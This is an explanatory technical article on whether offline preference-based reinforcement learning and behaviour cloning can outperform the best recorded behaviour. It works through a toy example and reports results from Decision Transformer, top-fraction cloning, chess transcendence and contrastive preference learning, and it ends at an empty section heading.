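# Can offline preference learning produce better behaviour than the best in its data?

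## What it means to exceed the best behaviour in the data

Offline preference-based learning trains a decision-making system from a fixed set of recorded behaviour and from judgements about which of two recordings is better. It is a form of reinforcement learning, the part of machine learning in which a system learns to choose actions that earn reward. People use it when live trial and error would be dangerous or expensive, as in medicine or driving, and when most people can recognise good behaviour but nobody can write a formula for it. The recordings often come from mediocre performers, so it matters whether the trained system can do better than the best of them. That depends partly on the method and partly on what "better than the data" means, and published claims use quite different standards.

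### Policies, rollouts and returns

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A rollout, which many papers call a trajectory or a demonstration, is one recorded episode of a policy acting. Each step earns a reward, and the sum of the rewards over a rollout is its return. Many papers discount later rewards by multiplying a reward that arrives t steps in by γ^t, with γ a little below 1. The quality of a policy is its expected return, the average return over all the rollouts it would produce. The behaviour policy is the policy, or mixture of policies, that produced the recorded rollouts.

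A toy problem with two decisions shows most of the difficulty. In state A, action a1 gives a reward of 5 and a2 gives 2, and both lead to state B. In B, b1 gives 1, b2 gives 5 and b3 gives 9, and then the episode ends. Rewards and transitions are deterministic. The data consist of two rollouts, neither of which includes b3. The first takes a1 then b1, for a return of 6, and the second takes a2 then b2, for a return of 7.

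*Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines training as offline, in the strict sense, when the learner receives a static dataset and has no contact with the environment before the finished policy is deployed. As Levine and colleagues point out, a policy can only beat its data by acting differently from it, so the learner must estimate what would have happened under a course of action nobody took.

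Behaviour cloning avoids that problem because it only imitates the data. It is supervised learning in which each recorded state is an input, the recorded action is the correct output, and training maximises the probability of the recorded actions. A clone of both toy rollouts picks a1 half the time and b1 half the time, for an expected return of 3.5 + 3 = 6.5, the average of the two rollouts. Over long episodes, a clone can do worse than the behaviour it copies, because one mistake takes it into a state missing from the data, where it is more likely to make another. Levine and colleagues give the standard result that, even if every recorded action is optimal, the best possible bound on the clone's expected mistakes grows with the square of the episode length. The bound grows only linearly if the learner can visit new states and receive the right action for each.

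### Preference pairs and the Bradley–Terry formula

In preference-based learning, the learner sees states, actions and labels, but not the rewards of 5, 2, 1 and so on. A preference pair is two pieces of behaviour plus a label marking the better one. The pieces may be whole rollouts or segments, which are short stretches cut out of rollouts. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed human judges clips of one to two seconds in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*.

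To turn labels into something a policy can maximise, most methods assume the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for the outcomes of pairwise contests. Let S₁ and S₂ be the sums of predicted reward over the two segments. Then

P(first preferred to second) = exp(S₁) / (exp(S₁) + exp(S₂)).

The reward model, usually a neural network, predicts the reward at each step. Training adjusts its weights to make the recorded labels as probable as possible under the formula. The formula depends only on the difference between the two rollouts' totals, S₁ − S₂. A difference of 0 gives the first rollout a 50% chance of being preferred, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. Ren and Xie (2026) therefore note in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* that raising every rollout's total by the same constant changes no prediction.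 This is harmless because it doesn't change which policy is chosen either. Real judges also sometimes make mistakes even when the right answer is obvious, and Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that one answer in ten is random.

Researchers disagree about whether people judge segments by summed reward. *Contrastive Preference Learning* (Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues, 2023) describes a task that gives reward only for reaching a goal. Two segments that both miss the goal have equal sums, yet people would prefer the one that moves towards it. The paper therefore keeps the form of the formula but replaces summed reward with regret, the value a segment loses compared with optimal behaviour. It also fits the policy itself instead of a reward model.

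### Four yardsticks

*Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* (Brown, Goo and Niekum, 2019) gives two definitions of success. A policy beats the demonstrator if its expected return under the true reward exceeds the average return of the demonstrations, and it beats the best demonstration if its expected return exceeds the highest of those returns. A clone of the best rollouts and the best policy that the data covers are also useful benchmarks. The values in the toy problem are as follows.

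| Yardstick | Behaviour | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the rollouts | both recordings | 6.5 |
| Best rollout | a2, b2 | 7 |
| Clone of the best rollout | a2, b2 | 7 |
| Best policy the data covers | a1, b2 | 10 |
| (True optimum) | a1, b3 | 14 |

Exceeding the demonstrator's average is a weak standard, because a plain clone can sometimes do it. Brown and colleagues observe that a clone usually performs about as well as the demonstrator's average, and slightly better if the demonstrator's errors are spread evenly at random, because the clone then learns the most common action rather than the errors. In their experiments on the Atari game Pong, the demonstrations averaged 3.7 points and the best scored 14.0. A plain clone averaged 8.6, which is above the demonstrator's average but below the best demonstration. Brown and colleagues also prove a sufficient condition for improvement, but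 it concerns only the average.

The maximum is a stricter standard but an unreliable one. On another Atari game, Q\*bert, the clone averaged about 1,014 points without any preference learning, while the best demonstration scored 850. The clone's average is noisy (the standard deviation was 721, and the paper reports the best of three training runs), but it shows how low the maximum can be when there are only ten or so mediocre demonstrations. The maximum can also be too high, because it is the score of a single rollout, which may have been lucky, while the policy has to reach it on average.

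The clone of the best rollouts is a baseline for more elaborate methods. Anyone who can rank rollouts can discard the poor ones and copy the rest (top-fraction cloning), so a method that uses the same ranking to fit a reward model ought to do better than that. In the toy problem, this clone scores exactly what the best rollout scored, but on real tasks it may not. For HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, Brown and colleagues report that the average and best demonstration returns were both 187.7, while a clone averaged −115.9.

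The best covered policy is the best policy a learner can build by freely combining recorded actions. Joining a1 from one rollout to b2 from the other gives a return of 10, which neither rollout reached. This is called recombination, or stitching in many papers. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (2018) restricts a standard value-learning algorithm to actions that occur in the data. It proves that in a deterministic environment the algorithm converges to the best policy made of such actions, provided that the data also contain what follows each recorded step. Unlike a preference learner, this algorithm is given the true rewards. *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realizability and Single-policy Concentrability* (2022) proposes the best covered policy as the target whenever the data do not cover the true optimum.

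A method can therefore go from 7 to 10 by correctly identifying which recorded action is better in each state, without any new knowledge of the environment. Going from 10 to 14 requires b3, which a method restricted to recorded actions will never find, however many rollouts it gets. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) states this limit for the same restricted algorithm.

### What each kind of comparison reveals

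Suppose first that people compare the two whole rollouts. They tend to prefer the one with a2 and b2, which returns 7 rather than 6. The Bradley–Terry formula depends only on a total, the advantage of a2 over a1 plus the advantage of b2 over b1. The true values are −3 and +4, which add up to +1, so 73% of judges should pick the better rollout. But infinitely many other splits fit the labels equally well. A reward model with one number per action, trained by gradient descent from zero, assigns a2 and b2 an advantage of 0.5 each. The policy that maximises this reward takes a2, the wrong first action, and earns 7, just as the clone does. Judging by regret would not help, since the preferred rollout falls 7 short of the optimum and the other falls 8 short, which gives the same order.

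Comparing segments does help. The rewards for a1 and a2 are 5 and 2, so about 95% of labels favour a1 when the two are compared. When b2 is compared with b1, about 98% favour b2. The reward model then ranks both choices correctly, and the policy that maximises it takes a1 and then b2, for a total reward of 10.

This works only if the judges look at the segments themselves. T-REX, the method in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019), also trains on short segments, but each segment inherits the rank of the rollout it came from. In the toy problem, a segment containing a1 would lose to one containing a2 because a1 was in the worse rollout. The paper acknowledges that such labels are noisy. The errors may average out over many rollouts of varied quality, but the toy problem has only two. It also matters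 which segments are compared. In Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the segments generally started from different states. In the toy problem, comparing a1 with b2, which both have a reward of 5, does not by itself determine the better action for either choice.

Whole-rollout comparisons can still identify a policy better than any in the data if the right rollouts are included. Add a third and worse rollout, a2 then b1, with a return of 3. The rollout a1, b1 beats it by 6 to 3, and the two differ only in the first action, so the label favours a1. The rollout a2, b2 beats it by 7 to 3, and the two differ only in the second action, so that label favours b2. With the worse rollout added, three whole-rollout labels are enough to find the policy that scores 10, even though the best rollout in the data still scores 7. Ren and Xie prove more generally that whole-rollout preferences can suffice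 for near-optimal behaviour if the data cover the states and actions of a good policy well enough, though this requires more rollouts. Their theorem assumes that the behaviour policy chooses its action in B independently of its action in A. The original pair of rollouts violates that assumption, because a1 always comes with b1 and a2 with b2.

Neither kind of comparison gives any information about b3. In a second world, identical except that the reward for b3 is 0, the rollouts and labels would be the same. Any learner would therefore arrive at the same policy in both worlds, and that policy would be wrong in at least one of them. *On Instance-Dependent Bounds for Offline Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2022) uses this construction, with three actions of which only one appears in the data, to prove that an offline algorithm can have a shortfall that no amount of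 such data removes.

A neural reward model produces a number for any input, including b3. The number may even be right if b3 resembles the actions that people preferred, but that depends on the assumption that similar-looking actions have similar worth, which the labels can't be used to test. Fitting preferences also doesn't by itself keep a policy away from untried actions. Hejna and colleagues show that policies that put high probability on actions outside the dataset can fit a finite set of preference pairs just as well as policies that stay inside it. Many offline methods therefore add pessimism, which means scoring an action low where the data contain little about it. In the toy problem, a pessimistic method gives up the 14 to be safe in the world where b3 yields nothing.

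### What "offline" refers to

"Offline" can describe the labels, the reward learning or the whole of training. The labels are offline if people gave all of them before training began. The reward learning is offline if it needs only recorded rollouts. Training as a whole is offline if, in addition, the policy never interacts with the environment before deployment. Christiano and colleagues worked online throughout. The policy acted, people compared new clips of its behaviour, the reward model changed, and the policy adapted. They found that new labels stopped the policy from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model, which fixed labels cannot do.

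T-REX uses offline labels and learns its reward model offline, but it then trains the policy in the environment, with the learned reward as the score. Brown and colleagues report returns that are often more than twice the best demonstration's, but this is not a result about learning from fixed data alone. A policy trained this way can try b3 and see where it leads, though it still doesn't learn b3's true value, because the reward model supplies the score. The automatically ranked method of Brown, Goo and Niekum uses the environment even earlier, and only its original demonstrations are fixed. It runs a clone with varying amounts of random noise, ranks the resulting rollouts by how little noise they had, and fits the reward model to those rankings.

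*Beyond Reward* (2023) assumes a strict version of the offline setting, with a static dataset, existing labels and no online rollouts during training. In *From Reward-Free Representations to Preferences*, Yang, Hsu and colleagues (2026) say the usual procedure in this setting is to fit a reward or preference model and then run offline reinforcement learning on the unlabelled recordings.

Several methods fall in between. *Fine-tuning Behavioral Cloning Policies with Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) clones behaviour from offline data, then asks an expert about new rollouts, exploring only policies that are plausible given the offline data. In *Preference Elicitation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Pace and Schölkopf (2024) never use the real environment, but they collect new labels on rollouts simulated by a model learned from the data. A judge could then be asked about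 b3, but would see only the model's prediction of its outcome. *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023) keeps the rollouts fixed and chooses which pairs to show a person as learning proceeds. Its system learned to orbit counter-clockwise, a behaviour that its recordings never explicitly show. This is evidence that a system can learn new behaviour from old rollouts when a person continues to answer questions about them.

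## Cloning only the top rollouts

Top-fraction cloning, also called %BC or filtered behaviour cloning, is the simplest way to use a ranking of recorded behaviour. It sorts the rollouts by true return, keeps the best X%, and runs ordinary behaviour cloning on those. It uses the rewards only for sorting. Developers of language models do something similar when they fine-tune on only the best-rated answers.

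A preference learner can't select rollouts this way, because it isn't given the true rewards. Top-fraction cloning is therefore an oracle baseline in studies of preference learning, meaning that it uses information the competing methods lack. Hejna and colleagues, for instance, report %BC scores beside those of their own preference learner. A complete and error-free ranking of whole rollouts would work as well as the returns, since only the order matters, but a limited set of noisy labels on short segments doesn't provide one.

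Other methods can outperform the "oracle" clone, despite its name. The clone is trained on the rollouts that were best overall, but without information about which steps made them good. In the toy problem it scores 7, while a learner with segment labels can score 10 without access to any returns.

### The Decision Transformer comparison

*Decision Transformer* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the name %BC for cloning only the top X% of timesteps, ordered by the return of the episode they came from. At X = 100% this is plain cloning, and as X approaches zero it becomes copying the single best rollout. Chen and colleagues used %BC to check whether their own system, also called Decision Transformer, was simply imitating the high-return part of its data. That system is a sequence model of the kind used for language. At each step of a recorded rollout, it receives the return still to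 come, the state and the previous actions, and learns to predict the next action. At test time the user enters a high target return, and the program lowers the target as rewards arrive.

Most of the data came from D4RL, a benchmark of recordings from simulated robots, and Chen and colleagues built matching datasets for a reaching task. The "medium" datasets hold a million steps from one policy that scores about a third as high as an expert. The "medium-replay" datasets hold the steps an agent recorded while training to that level, so their quality varies far more. The comparison method was conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline reinforcement learning method that estimates the value of actions pessimistically. A score of 100 corresponds to an expert policy.

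| Dataset | Top 10% | Top 25% | Top 40% | All data | CQL | Decision Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, HalfCheetah | 42.9 | 43.0 | 43.1 | 43.1 | 44.4 | 42.6 |
| Medium, Hopper | 65.9 | 65.2 | 65.3 | 63.9 | 58.0 | 67.6 |
| Medium, Walker | 78.8 | 80.9 | 78.8 | 77.3 | 79.2 | 74.0 |
| Medium, Reacher | 51.0 | 48.9 | 58.2 | 58.4 | 26.0 | 51.2 |
| Medium-replay, HalfCheetah | 40.8 | 40.9 | 41.1 | 4.3 | 46.2 | 36.6 |
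| Medium-replay, Hopper | 70.6 | 58.6 | 31.0 | 27.6 | 48.6 | 82.7 |
| Medium-replay, Walker | 70.4 | 67.8 | 67.2 | 36.9 | 26.7 | 66.6 |
| Medium-replay, Reacher | 33.1 | 16.2 | 10.7 | 5.4 | 19.0 | 18.0 |
| Average | 56.7 | 52.7 | 49.4 | 39.5 | 43.5 | 56.1 |

On average, cloning the top 10% did slightly better than Decision Transformer and much better than CQL. Chen and colleagues took CQL's D4RL scores from the original CQL paper. Filtering helped only where the rollouts differed in quality. Cloning the top 10% instead of all the data lowered the average score on the four medium datasets from 60.7 to 59.7, but raised it on the four medium-replay datasets from 18.6 to 53.7.

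The choice of X is a second piece of privileged information. Chen and colleagues point out that finding the best X requires running the resulting policies in the environment, so they call %BC "not a realistic approach". In this table, picking the best X separately for each dataset raises the average only slightly, to 57.9 from 56.7 for a fixed 10%.

The choice of how much data to clone mattered much more on Atari, where the training data was a 1% sample of another agent's recordings, about 500,000 steps per game. Cloning the top 10% gave the worst result in all four games. In Pong, the clone of everything averaged 9.7 points, while the clone of the top 10% averaged −20.3, close to the −21 scored by random play. The 10% clone alone would therefore have been an easy baseline for a new method to beat.

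Chen and colleagues also ran a version of the Hopper task in which all the reward arrives at the last step. On the medium-replay data, CQL's score fell from 48.6 to 2.0. The top-fraction clone stayed at 70.6 because it ranks rollouts by total reward, which the delay doesn't change. So when the clone beats an offline learner, the timing of the rewards may be the cause.

Two smaller results hint that Decision Transformer can do something a filter can't. Chen and colleagues trained it on random walks to find the shortest path through a graph, and 15.8% of the paths it generated were new combinations of segments from different walks. In the Atari game Seaquest, they asked for returns above the highest in the dataset and report that the system could sometimes extrapolate. However, its Seaquest score was only 2.5 on a scale where a professional player gets 100, and the graph task used an extra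 preference for short paths that the other experiments didn't use. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, still describes recombination as the central limitation of this approach.

### How recent papers use the baseline

In *Should We Ever Prefer Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Omori, Dong and Ross (2025) responded to a 2024 claim that Decision Transformer does best when rewards are sparse and the data is poor. They discarded the low-return rollouts and cloned the rest with a small, plain neural network. When rewards were sparse, this matched or beat Decision Transformer on robot manipulation tasks and D4RL locomotion.

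*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that imitation methods have scored about as well as other offline methods under the same test conditions. It also cites evidence that cloning is effective when developers can do only a few trial runs. This is a practical advantage because a method with many settings may need many trials to tune well.

The clone's performance depends on the type of network. The usual policy network predicts one average action with some spread around it, which works badly if the recordings contain two different good actions in the same state. Diffusion and consistency models can represent both. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), cloning with these models matches many popular offline reinforcement learning methods on D4RL without using rewards. A method that beats a clone that uses the usual network may therefore do so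 because it has a better network.

The filter can also put the rival at a disadvantage. In *When Life Gives You BC, Make Q-functions* (2026), a real robot learned to insert a peg from successful human demonstrations. The clone succeeded 70% of the time. CalQL, an offline method that learns cautious estimates of value, got the same successful demonstrations and did much worse, and one version made jerky movements that caused four safety violations. The paper concludes that such methods can't learn good values from small sets of successes. This is plausible, since a learner that has only seen success has little to tell it which actions lead to failure. Data selected to suit the clone is a poor test of methods that learn from mistakes. (The paper's own method did reach 100% over 20 trials, but it practised on the robot.)

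### Why a clone can fall below the rollouts it copies

A clone of only the best rollouts, such as the top 10%, can perform worse than those rollouts, as Chen and colleagues found in their Key-to-Door task. The agent is rewarded only if it picks up a key in one room, crosses an empty room, and then reaches a door. The recorded rollouts used random actions, which succeed about 3% of the time. Chen and colleagues cloned only the successful rollouts, yet the clone succeeded 69.9% of the time with 1,000 recorded rollouts and 95.1% with 10,000.

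So the quantity of data matters as well as its quality, and filtering trades one for the other. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, give a bound that makes the trade visible. Up to constants, and assuming that no rollout can return more than 1, the clone's expected shortfall against the optimal policy is at most

(C\* − 1)H/2 + |S|Hι/N.

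H is the effective length of the task, 1/(1 − γ), |S| is the number of states, N is the number of recorded steps, and ι is a logarithmic factor. C\* measures how badly the data match optimal behaviour. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, of how often the optimal policy visits a pair to how often that pair occurs in the data. It equals 1 if the optimal policy produced the data. The first term is the error from copying mediocre behaviour, and the second is the error from reaching states that the data don't contain.

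Keeping a fraction α of the data can lower C\*, but it replaces N with αN. Suppose the bound's two terms are 0.30 and 0.02 with all the data, for a total of 0.32. Keeping the top 10% multiplies the second term by ten, to 0.20. If the first term falls to 0.05, the total improves to 0.25. Keeping only 5% raises the second term to 0.40, which is worse than not filtering even if every remaining rollout is perfect. The numbers are invented and the bound is worst-case, so they don't predict actual scores, but the Atari results have the same pattern.

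A tight filter can also make small errors compound more, because the poor rollouts it removes may be the only ones that visit the states a mistake leads to.

The remaining reason is luck, which applies whenever the environment is random. Consider a single decision between a safe action that always returns 6 and a gamble that returns 10 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, for an average of 3. Suppose the data contain 50 rollouts of each, and exactly 15 of the gambles paid off.

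| Share kept | Average return of the kept rollouts | Expected return of the clone |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 10.0 | 3.0 |
| Top 40% | 7.5 | 4.9 |
| Top 65% | 6.9 | 5.3 |
| All | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The ten best rollouts are all winning gambles, so their clone always gambles and earns 3 on average, which is less than the average of the unfiltered data. More data of the same kind would not help. The average return of the kept rollouts can't be used to detect the problem, since it is highest where the clone is worst. Decision Transformer has the same weakness when the user sets its target return to 10. Chen and colleagues mention the problem only in their conclusion, where they suggest conditioning on a distribution of returns for random environments.

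A preference learner may do better here. When judges compare a safe rollout with a gamble, about 70% of the labels favour the safe one, because the gamble usually scores zero. A reward model that assigns one number to each action then ranks the safe action higher, and the resulting policy scores 6, twice as much as the top-10% clone. It does this without combining parts of different rollouts or trying new actions.

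### Why a clone can exceed its sources

A clone can also do better than all the experts who produced its data, if the experts make different mistakes. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied this with chess in *Transcendence*. They define transcendence as achieving a higher average reward than the best of those experts.

Their theory depends on temperature, a setting that controls how the trained model picks its actions. At temperature 1 the model samples actions in the proportions it has learned, and near temperature 0 it almost always takes the most likely one. Suppose there are two kinds of position with four possible moves in each. Expert 1 always finds the right move in the first kind and moves at random in the second, and expert 2 does the reverse. If both kinds are equally common, each expert is right 62.5% of the time. A perfect clone of their combined games gives the right move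 a probability of 62.5% in every position and each wrong move 12.5%. At temperature 1, the clone therefore does no better than either expert. But the right move is always the most likely, so a clone that takes the most likely move is right every time.

Zhang and colleagues prove that at temperature 1, a perfect clone of a mixture of experts never beats the best of them, because its average reward is the average of theirs. They also prove that the clone does beat the best expert at a low enough temperature, provided that always taking the clone's most likely action would also beat that expert. In effect, the model is then taking a majority vote. This can happen even with a single expert who makes random mistakes, and Brown and colleagues noticed the same effect in their plain clones. The proofs assume unlimited data and experts who all face the same distribution of positions.

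Zhang and colleagues used about one billion human games played on the website Lichess between January and October 2023. They trained separate models on the games of players rated up to 1000, up to 1300 and up to 1500. Each was a transformer with 50 million parameters that learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game. The models' input never included the board, the rules or the players' ratings. To rate the models, they had each one play 100 games against each of three levels of the chess program Stockfish, and counted five failed attempts at a legal move as a loss.

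At a temperature of 0.001, the models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. At a temperature of 1, neither model outperformed the players it was trained on. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't outperform them at any temperature.

The gain came mostly from a minority of positions. In games that the 1000-rated model played against Stockfish's lowest level, lowering the temperature raised its estimated chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, but by more than 5 in some positions. This fits the idea that weak players play reasonably until they blunder, and that they blunder in different places.

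Zhang and colleagues suggest that the strongest group yielded no gain because its games were too alike, and they do find less variety of moves in the data with higher rating caps. The evidence is thin. They compare only three datasets, which differ in strength as well as variety, and they could measure variety only in positions that recur often, mainly openings and endgames. If they are right, a tight filter has another drawback, because the best few rollouts may all come from similar performers, and a vote would not remove the errors those performers share.

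The chess experiments differ from top-fraction cloning in both their training data and their comparison. Their rating caps kept the weaker players, whereas top-fraction cloning keeps the best rollouts. They also compared models with players by rating, which measures average strength over many games. The best single rollout in chess is a win, which no policy can exceed, so the chess models beat the best contributor to their data without beating the best behaviour in it. Zhang and colleagues say that their results are not evidence that a model can produce solutions beyond a human expert.

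Low temperature doesn't always help either. In *Reward Observability and the Limits of Offline Checkpoint Selection* (2026), a top-fraction clone learned a landing task from successful human landings only. Over 20 test episodes it averaged +185.6 when it sampled its actions and −190.2 when it always took the most likely one. The human pilots had fired the main engine in short bursts, on 42.3% of the steps. A policy that always takes the majority action can't reproduce those bursts, because at many moments the majority action was not to fire. Always taking the most likely action works when each state has one right action and mistakes scatter around it, but fails when the right behaviour is itself a mixture of actions.

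Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, extend the idea to language models. They distinguish three ways a model can outperform the sources of its data, which they call skill denoising, skill selection and skill generalization. The chess result is an example of the first. They test all three with simulated experts who each know part of a network of facts, and again find that certain kinds of diversity in the data help.

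### When offline reinforcement learning does better than cloning

Kumar and colleagues investigated why some studies found offline reinforcement learning far better than cloning and others found it worse. They prove that if the optimal policy produced all the data, no offline method can improve on cloning in the worst case. The clone errs only in states missing from the data, and the other methods have no information about those states either.

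If the data are slightly imperfect or the starting states differ at test time, however, offline reinforcement learning can do better than cloning when few states are critical. A robot reaching for an object can approach it in many ways, and only the grasp has to be exact. A reinforcement learner learns from the rewards that many of the approaches are equally good, while a clone uses its data to reproduce the recorded ones.

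The pessimistic learner's advantage over cloning is largest when the data are noisy but cover what a good policy would do. Its shortfall can then grow with the square root of the task's length, while the bound for cloning grows in proportion to the length. Kumar and colleagues extend the argument to cloning only the top fraction of rollouts. Filtering can bring the data closer to optimal behaviour, but the bound still grows in proportion to the task's length, and filtering discards failures that the pessimistic learner can use.

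Kumar and colleagues gave CQL data from a noisy expert and gave the clone an equal amount of clean expert data. On three simulated manipulation tasks, the clone succeeded 14.5%, 17.4% and 33.2% of the time, against 85.7%, 90.3% and 92.4% for CQL. When both had clean expert data, CQL did about as well as the clone or worse before tuning. After tuning, which used no extra interaction, CQL beat the clone on all three manipulation tasks. On a door-opening task with human demonstrations, the clone still led by 86.3% to 79.1%.

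These results are strong evidence against plain cloning on long tasks with sparse rewards, but the main experiments don't include top-fraction cloning. A noisy expert's successes might be better training data than clean expert data because they include recoveries from mistakes, so the clean data may not be the best that a filter could deliver. The case against the filter therefore depends on the theory.

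### Top rollouts on a real robot

Zhou, Ke and colleagues (2022), in *Real World Offline Reinforcement Learning with Realistic Data Source*, tried the filter on a physical robot arm. They used a hand-designed scripted policy to collect about 3,000 rollouts of four tasks: reaching a position, sliding a heavy glass lid, lifting it, and picking it up and placing it. They scored each rollout by the highest reward it reached at any moment, not by the sum of its rewards.

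| Task | Average of the data | Clone of all data | Clone of the top rollouts | Best offline method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach | 0.960 | 0.924 | 0.899 (top 90%) | 0.925 |
| Slide | 0.819 | 0.681 | 0.659 (top 90%) | 0.767 |
| Lift | 0.948 | 0.823 | 0.784 (top 90%) | 0.880 |
| Pick and place | 0.875 | 0.818 | 0.789 (top 90% or 70%), 0.723 (top 50%) | 0.750 |

Removing the worst rollouts gave no gain on any task, but there isn't enough evidence to say that it did harm. The differences were small compared with the spread between test runs, which had a standard deviation of at least 0.15 on every task except reaching. It was also a mild test of filtering, because most of the recorded rollouts were already good and, on three tasks, Zhou and colleagues discarded only a tenth of them. The medium datasets in D4RL would lead us to expect this result, since ranking rollouts of similar quality provides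 little useful information.

A method can beat top-fraction cloning and still do worse than the average behaviour in its data. On sliding and lifting, an offline method called implicit Q-learning beat both the full-data clone and the top-fraction clone, and the differences from the full-data clone were statistically significant. But it scored 0.767 on sliding, while the scripted policy that produced the data averaged 0.819 and reached 0.93 at its best.

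Beating this baseline is therefore evidence about how well the method uses the data, and fairly weak evidence unless the clone was good. A fair test needs several values of X, including 100%, the same type of network for both methods, and evaluation both by sampling actions and by taking the most likely one. If the method still wins, it has learned something that selecting whole rollouts doesn't provide. In a random environment, that may only be a better estimate of which actions were lucky. In a deterministic environment with plentiful data, recombining parts of different rollouts becomes a more likely explanation, though the method could also win by learning from poor rollouts how to recover from errors. To claim that the policy exceeds the best recorded behaviour, researchers have to compare its average return with the highest return in the dataset, not with the clone's score.

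A tie with the clone is a stronger result for a preference learner than for a method that sees the rewards, because the preference learner has only labels. The clone had the true returns, and its value of X may have been tuned in the environment. A tie would be useful to someone who has labels but no reward function, even if the policy is no better than the rollouts it came from.

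## Learning a policy directly from preferences

Direct methods use no reward model and adjust the policy until its action probabilities explain the labels. Hejna and colleagues introduced one such method, contrastive preference learning (CPL), in 2023 and claim that it can do better than the best behaviour in its data.

### From regret to a training rule

CPL assumes that people judge segments by regret. V\*(s) is the expected return from state s under the optimal policy, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s and acting optimally afterwards. The advantage of the action is A\*(s, a) = Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is zero for the best action and negative for the rest. Regret is the advantage with its sign reversed. CPL uses the summed advantages of two segments in the Bradley–Terry formula, where most methods use summed rewards.

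One could train a network to predict advantages from this formula and then extract a policy from the network. But an arbitrary function of states and actions usually isn't the advantage function of any reward. A valid advantage function has to satisfy a condition in every state, and Hejna and colleagues point out that enforcing this condition is intractable for large networks with continuous actions, such as the movements of a robot arm.

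They get around this with a result from maximum-entropy reinforcement learning, in which a policy earns a bonus for acting randomly on top of its reward. A positive number α sets the size of the bonus. If A\* counts the bonus as well as the reward, the optimal policy is

π\*(a | s) = exp(A\*(s, a) / α),

and taking logarithms gives A\*(s, a) = α log π\*(a | s). A policy network therefore already contains an advantage function, which is α times the logarithm of its probabilities. The condition that was hard to enforce now holds automatically, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1.

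The last step is to substitute this into the preference formula. Let L₊ be the sum of log π(a | s) over the preferred segment, and L₋ the same sum over the losing one. Leaving out discounting, the loss for one preference pair is

−log [ exp(αL₊) / (exp(αL₊) + exp(αL₋)) ].

Training lowers this by making the recorded actions in preferred segments more probable relative to those in losing segments. It needs no reward model, no value function and no new rollouts. (DPO, a method for tuning language models, is the special case in which both segments are one step long and start in the same state.)

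In the toy problem from the first section, about 95% of segment labels favour a1 over a2. With α = 1, the loss is then lowest when the policy makes a1 about 20 times as likely as a2. For b2 over b1, the ratio is about 55. If the policy gives no probability to the unrecorded action b3, sampling from it returns 9.8 on average, and always taking the most likely action returns 10. The best rollout returned 7, so CPL has recombined the two rollouts. With only these two rollouts, it needs segment labels to do this, as a reward model does.

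Hejna and colleagues prove that CPL finds the optimal policy if people judge by regret and the number of labels is unlimited. The proof requires the policy to match the preference probabilities for every possible pair of segments, so it gives no guarantee about actions missing from the data. They also prove that CPL always learns the optimal policy for some reward function, however few labels it has. This second guarantee is weak because the proof uses α log π as the reward, where π is the learned policy, and the same construction works for a terrible policy.

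### What regret labels already contain

An offline method that learns from rewards has to work out which actions lead to good outcomes later. CPL does not need to do this because regret labels already reflect those later outcomes.

Suppose we change the toy problem so that a1 gives a reward of 8 and ends the episode, while a2 still gives 2 and leads to state B. A judge who compares the actions by reward prefers a1. A judge who compares them by regret knows that a2 followed by b3 would return 11, so a1 has a regret of 3 and a2 has none, and about 95% of their labels favour a2. A learner can pick a2 from these labels without any information about B, because the labels already reflect the judge's planning.

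The example also shows how CPL can end up below the best rollout even though every label is right. The judge prefers a2 because of b3, which isn't in the data. A CPL policy that stays with recorded actions will take a2 and then b2, for a return of 7, when it could have had 8 by taking a1. Regret labels are based on what an optimal policy would do next, which the learned policy may not be able to do.

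### Keeping the policy near the data

The basic loss depends only on the difference between L₊ and L₋, so it doesn't discourage a policy from favouring unrecorded actions. To correct this, Hejna and colleagues adapted a term from an earlier direct method, DPPO, by An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*. It multiplies L₋ by a number λ between 0 and 1, which was 0.5 in the main experiments:

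−log [ exp(αL₊) / (exp(αL₊) + exp(αλL₋)) ].

Two policies can illustrate the effect of λ, with α set to 0.1 as in the experiments. The first gives the preferred segment a summed log-probability of −10 and the losing segment −14. The second gives them −20 and −24. The difference is 4 in both cases, so both policies have a basic loss of 0.51. With λ = 0.5, the first has a loss of 0.85 and the second 1.17, so training now favours the first policy, which makes the recorded actions more probable overall.

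This keeps the policy near the data but not necessarily inside it. In the main robot experiments, the policy outputs one action for each state, and the program replaces log π(a | s) with minus the squared distance between that action and the recorded one. Suppose the action is a single number, such as the speed of a gripper, and in the same state the preferred segment has 0.4 and the losing segment 0.2. Under the basic loss, the policy can always improve its score by raising the speed. With λ = 0.5, the best score is at 0.6, whereas a clone of the preferred segment would choose 0.4.

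So the losing example can push a CPL policy past every action in the data. This extrapolation helps if faster is better up to 0.6, but it is a mistake if the object slips out of the gripper at 0.5, and the label would be the same in both cases. With real data the effect is less clean, since many pairs push the policy in different directions and two segments rarely pass through exactly the same states. But cloning can't extrapolate this way, and this is one way a direct method could exceed its data.

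### The MetaWorld experiment

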